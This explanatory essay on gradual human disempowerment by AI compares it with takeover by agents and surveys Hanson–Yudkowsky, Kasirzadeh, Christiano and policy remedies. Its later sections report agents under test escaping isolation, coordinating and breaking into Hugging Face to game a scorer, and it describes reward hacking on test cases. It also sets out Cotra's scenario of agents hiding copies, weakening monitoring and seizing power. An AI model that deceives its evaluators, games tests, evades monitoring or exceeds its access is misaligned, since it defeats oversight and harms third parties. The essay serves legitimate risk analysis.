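Governments could track AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, how much cultural content it produces, and its use in making policy and deciding legal cases. This would warn them while people still had the power to act. Labour's share of income is a poor substitute for these measures because many other things affect it. A better measure might be the proportion of loan rejections that a person can overturn, or how often managers do overturn them. The paper doesn't specify what level should trigger a response.

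Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI out of some roles, and restrict its ability to own property. A rule that applies to every company removes the competitive disadvantage of keeping people involved, but only in countries that adopt it. It would also need to guard against the approval fatigue that Mitchell et al. describe. An official who must sign 500 decisions a day meets the legal requirement without providing any oversight, so the law might have to limit how many one person can approve.

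A tax on revenue from AI discourages automation and raises money for people who lose their jobs. The size of the tax determines which of these it mostly does. Suppose a job costs $50,000 a year when a person does it and $20,000 when AI does it. A tax of $10,000 per job raises money, but AI is still less expensive, so the job is lost. The tax has to exceed $30,000 to save the job, and then it raises nothing from that job. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and argues that governments should pass it soon, while they still have reasons to care about citizens.

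Taxing AI is an awkward remedy because, if it succeeded, it would create the kind of state that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about, one that no longer depends on its citizens for money. Paying the revenue directly to the public would help, but people would still need political power to protect those payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil income since 1982. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap.

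AI could also strengthen human influence by helping people take part in decisions. A tenant with no time to read a 2,000-page planning proposal could have an AI delegate read it, explain how it affects their street, and submit an objection. Governments could then consult far more people far more quickly. But the delegate may express its developer's views or its own errors. Sharma and colleagues use almost the same case, an AI-drafted public comment on clearing a forest, to illustrate how someone's actions can stop reflecting their values. A delegate would have to be easy to check and independent of companies with an interest in the result.

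The paper also calls for research on how to keep whole societies, rather than single AI systems, aligned with human interests. That field barely exists, and its methods would have to work on companies and governments that have reasons to resist them.

According to EconoTimes, the paper acknowledges that these measures could sacrifice some of AI's benefits, that companies would try to get round them, and that they may work less well without broad adoption and international coordination. A country that required human managers while its neighbours did not would risk losing its industries to them. David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, draws a simpler conclusion in his interview with Woodhouse: "We just need to stop." Stopping would prevent further losses of influence, but it would need the same agreement between rival companies and countries as the milder measures, and they would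 have to give up much more.

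## How gradual loss of control differs from seizure by one agent

Gradual disempowerment differs from the usual takeover story in that no agent plans it and it takes years. Writers often treat these as a single difference, but they are separate, because an agent can also take control slowly and a process without an agent can do its damage in minutes.

### Agent or no agent, sudden or gradual

History has examples of all four combinations:

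| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes control | The military coup in Chile in 1973 | Stalin's rise in the Soviet Communist Party in the 1920s |
| No agent intends the outcome | The flash crash of 2010 | Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerators and spray cans |

Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government in a day and ruled for 17 years. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, used the post to appoint supporters, and had no serious rival left by the end of 1929. The manufacturers of ozone-destroying gases damaged the ozone layer when they only wanted to sell coolants and propellants. Scientists warned about the gases in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out.

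One superintelligent system could seize power within days, or a group of agents could hide inside an AI company and extend its control over several years. AI could also cause harm without any plan. Automated systems could fail together after a shock, or people could gradually lose their influence as AI replaces their work.

The word "gradual" is ambiguous, because a danger can build up slowly and still do its harm all at once. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the Chilean coup as a precedent for sudden loss of control and the flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Prices collapsed within minutes in the crash, but Chin treats it as gradual because the switch to automated trading had taken years.

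Chin compares the risks on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents, and whether causes lead to effects in a linear chain or through feedback. None of them measures speed. Chin puts sudden loss of control in its own category mainly because it involves one agent and a simple chain of causes, whereas gradual loss of control involves many agents with a lot of feedback between them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate

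In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI system.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements secret until it can undercut almost every other industry. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community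 of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't change the engineers' brains, whereas an AI system that could redesign itself would improve the mind doing the redesigning. He also pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, so fairly small changes to a mind may make it far more capable. Hanson agreed that evolution had left plenty of room for improvement but didn't think this made the improvements easy to find, just as someone who can see that a car's bumper is too heavy may still not know how to make a car.

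Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought AI could bring rapid change. Hanson guessed that machine intelligence could eventually make the world economy double every week to month, instead of roughly every 16 years. Yudkowsky thought an AI system might go from below human ability to far above it in under a week, but said his argument would still work if this took two years. Hanson replied that if others noticed the system after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before.

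Hanson saw his main disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about locality, meaning whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. He imagined many developers who follow common standards, copy one another, and improve their systems mainly by adding knowledge. The whole AI sector could then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky expected progress to depend more on a few deep insights into how minds work, which one team could find first. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million, and he thought this was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

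One of Yudkowsky's arguments for a fast rise measures time in processor steps. A core running at two billion steps per second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. This range is narrow on a scale of all possible durations, so a self-improving system would probably need either less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky himself called this version "pretty naive". Its main weakness is that a fast processor doesn't speed up experiments, chip deliveries or the construction of power stations.

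So far, events have mostly followed Hanson's picture, with the leading companies only a few months apart. But that evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research. If methods improve sixfold a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much computation. If AI made research ten times as fast and rivals still needed four months to catch up, the same lead would be equivalent to having nearly 400 times as much computation. Rivals might also learn to copy faster, which would shrink the gap.

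Yudkowsky had another reply, which applies even if no AI system pulls ahead of the rest. He said it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't outrun each other than that, as a group, they won't outrun humans. If they did outrun humans, they could agree to write the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the economy. Hanson thought this unlikely, because AI systems would rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not want to threaten those rights by robbing people.

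A group's reliance on its own institutions only weakly protects outsiders, because the group can rob them without losing those institutions. American settlers, for example, took land from Native Americans for generations while settler courts enforced contracts between settlers. Outsiders are safer if they have allies inside the group or can fight back.

### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative risks

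*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the decisive route, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

An electricity grid shows how the second route works. If it can produce 20% more power than people need, it can lose 15% of its capacity in a storm and still meet demand. If cost-cutting has reduced the margin to 10%, the same storm causes a blackout. The storm is the immediate cause, but years of cost-cutting made the grid vulnerable to it.

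Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

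"Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative" identifies three differences between seizure by one agent and gradual loss of control. The decisive kind comes from one superintelligent system, and the accumulative kind from many AI systems. A superintelligence can disrupt almost every part of society, whereas ordinary systems each affect certain areas, such as jobs or the news. A superintelligence also gets stronger with every resource it takes, while in the accumulative case separate problems make each other worse and society loses its ability to recover.

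One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local problem can become a global one. This only partly answers the objection, because although the pandemic spread within weeks, most economies recovered within a few years, and connections between countries also helped distribute vaccines. The scenario makes a terrible crisis plausible but gives less reason to think it would be permanent.

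The scenario also involves agents, since someone or something launches the cyberattack. It differs from gradual disempowerment, which may involve no collapse. The electricity supply could keep working and the economy could keep growing while people lost their say in how both are run.

The distinction is most useful for deciding who should monitor which risks. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, like the controls on nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For accumulative risks, she recommends many regulators that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to track how trouble at one bank could spread to others. An inspector at an AI laboratory might catch a model that deceives its developers but would have no reason to notice that hospitals, banks and courts had started to depend on it.

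### The two dangers compared

This table compares a takeover with the gradual loss of human influence:

| | Takeover by AI agents | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI agents pursue goals that conflict with human control | Competition rewards replacing people, and institutions pursue proxies |
| Warning signs | Deception, secret coordination, resistance to shutdown | People overrule AI less often and lose the skills to do its work |
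| Who could stop it | The developer or a government, if it notices in time | Governments and companies, but usually only by acting together |
| Reversibility | Very low once the agents have won, because they would resist | High at first, then lower as people lose skills and bargaining power |
| Would aligning each AI system be enough? | Largely, unless the people who control the systems want to seize power | Disputed, because aligned systems could still serve owners who compete to replace people |

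The last row matters most for deciding what to work on. If aligning each system would prevent both dangers, AI companies could do most of the work needed to prevent them. Christiano leaned towards this view in his argument with Critch about the production web. But an AI system that is aligned with one company or one general may serve them at everyone else's expense, as an army of robots that obeyed a dictator would.

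Some ordinary remedies, such as liability, suit neither danger. Hanson suggested that developers should have to show they could pay for any harm their AI causes, perhaps through insurance, as he would require of someone who keeps pit bulls. After a takeover, nobody could collect. In a gradual loss of control, so many systems would each cause a little of the harm that a victim could hardly prove which one was responsible.

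### How much time is worth

Two risks of about the same size can call for different responses. Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe on the day its developer switches it on, and is safe from then on. Another technology has a 0.5% chance of causing one in each of the next ten years. The second risk adds up to

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The totals are almost the same, but the second technology leaves time to act from one year to the next. If a near miss in the third year persuades people to halve the risk from then on, the total falls to 3.2%, or to 1.5% if they remove the risk completely. No such warning is possible with the first system, so all precautions have to come before the developer switches it on.

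But a yearly risk continues after ten years unless someone stops it. At 0.5% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 39%.

Gradual loss of control also differs from this example because each year's loss can make people less able to respond. Suppose they lose 5% of their remaining influence every year, and can reverse the trend only while they have at least half of what they started with. They will drop below half in the fourteenth year. If new laws take five years to pass and take effect, people have to begin by the end of the eighth year, when they still have about two thirds of their influence. At that point, many of them will probably think the problem is exaggerated.

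### Christiano's two stages

A gradual loss of control could also turn into a takeover. Paul Christiano described how in *What failure looks like* (2019), which has one part about proxies and another about AI systems that seek influence.

In the first part, AI greatly improves people's ability to get things they can measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice will bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them, and a company can increase its profits by manipulating its customers.

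At first, people notice when a measure fails and choose a better one. As the economy becomes harder to understand, they need AI to do this too, and that AI has to be judged by another measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are worse. Countries that slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

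The second part concerns what training might produce. Developers try huge numbers of strategies for an AI system and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also try to score well, so that developers deploy it. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest also rewards systems for seeming honest. People could use other AI systems to catch the dishonest ones, but the systems doing the checking would be trained in the same way.

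Influence-seeking systems would be useful and well behaved as long as this helped them. During a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, some automated systems might fail and others might stop cooperating because they now had more to gain from controlling what came next. People who depended on these systems could not simply turn them off. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order one day and it was not carried out.

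The first part of Christiano's account has no central agent, while the second has many agents and could end suddenly. Selection links the two, because training could produce systems with goals of their own, as natural selection produced animals with theirs. Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but he thought it "very plausible" that this would happen by default. The reason he gave for hope is that training changes systems in small steps, so they might learn to do what people want before they are clever enough to benefit from scheming.

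He also noticed that if developers are good at correcting small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend money on prevention.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AI systems routinely do things their developers didn't intend in order to score well, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. It argues that this behaviour, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles that of a system motivated to do well in training and evaluations. Such a system treats the developer's proxy as its own goal and has no need for influence unless influence would improve its score.

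### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

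Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore broke into Hugging Face's computers, mainly to learn more about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

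No single agent was in charge. One important coordinator sent roughly 10% of the assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originally came from this coordinator. Other coordinators became more important during the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tests to get information for the group, and agents acting as recruiters pressed others to do the same.

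Critch's test for an agent-agnostic process is whether the outcome stays the same when any participant drops out. The attack would almost certainly have continued without any one of its ordinary members, but it is unclear how much it depended on the coordinators. Many agents stopped running around the start of 12 July, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified, and activity fell sharply. By then the attack had also produced little that helped fool the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue.

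The incident fits neither column of the table well. The agents had goals, deceived the system meant to judge them, and coordinated, as they would in a takeover. But their goal was a passing score, not power over people, and the episode took days. The incident is evidence against Hanson's argument that AI systems would find it hard to act together against people without institutions to keep the peace. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message, and they developed their own rules for sharing work, although these sometimes broke down.

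In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. Cotra imagines agents that secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands over more of its work to AI. Eventually the group controls how the company develops AI, and once governments and armies depend on those systems, the group can seize power.

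In August, Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The "50%" is an impression, and nobody knows how much further there is to go. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. This is reassuring about their motives, but it also explains why investigators could learn so much. Cotra worries that a later group would hide better and that people may not get another warning this clear.

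In Cotra's scenario, AI agents take over, but gradually. This depends on people continuing to delegate work to AI, which they would do for the same commercial reasons that drive gradual disempowerment.

### Why takeover might be the main danger

Gradual disempowerment can be complete only if AI can replace people almost everywhere, including in armies and governments. AI systems that capable could also seize power if they wanted to, probably long before the last people lost their influence. If they didn't want to, they would be excellent advisers who could warn people that they were losing influence and help them regain it. On this argument, the gradual route is either too slow to matter or fairly easy to correct, and the priority is to make sure that AI systems don't want power.

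People would also have many chances to change course during a gradual loss of control, whereas they would have none after a successful takeover by one agent. Jedlička borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. A society that gradually hands its work to AI makes thousands of such decisions and can stop at any of them, though stopping may have drawbacks.

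There is more direct evidence for the risk of seizure by one agent than for gradual loss of control. AI agents have already deceived, coordinated and broken into computers without permission, but no government has yet stopped listening to its citizens because AI made them unnecessary.

The assumption that honest AI advisers would be enough to prevent gradual loss of control is weak, because people can hear a clear warning and do nothing, as most governments did for years about climate change.

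### Why the gradual route might matter more

Gradual loss of control doesn't require AI systems to develop unwanted goals. Each step towards it can be legal, profitable and popular with customers. A laboratory could test every model thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because each would be doing what its user asked.

People may also be worse at responding to a gradual loss of control. During the 2008 debate, Hanson described a "bad guy bias" that makes people react more strongly to deliberate harm than to greater harm from disease or neglect. He expected this bias to make them worry too much about evil AI and too little about unintended catastrophes. Yudkowsky partly agreed. People kept asking him about terrorists building AI, when he wanted them to understand how well-meaning projects could go wrong. Almost everyone would unite against a takeover attempt they noticed, but every step of a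 gradual loss of control has supporters who benefit from it.

The most persuasive argument for working on gradual loss of control is that it makes a takeover easier. A hostile group of AI agents could do far more damage in a country where AI runs the power stations, banks and army, and nobody remembers how to run them without it, than in one where people still run them. A country could protect itself against both dangers by keeping enough trained staff to operate essential services without AI, and by practising from time to time. This would cost money every year, so a power company that skipped it could charge its customers less.
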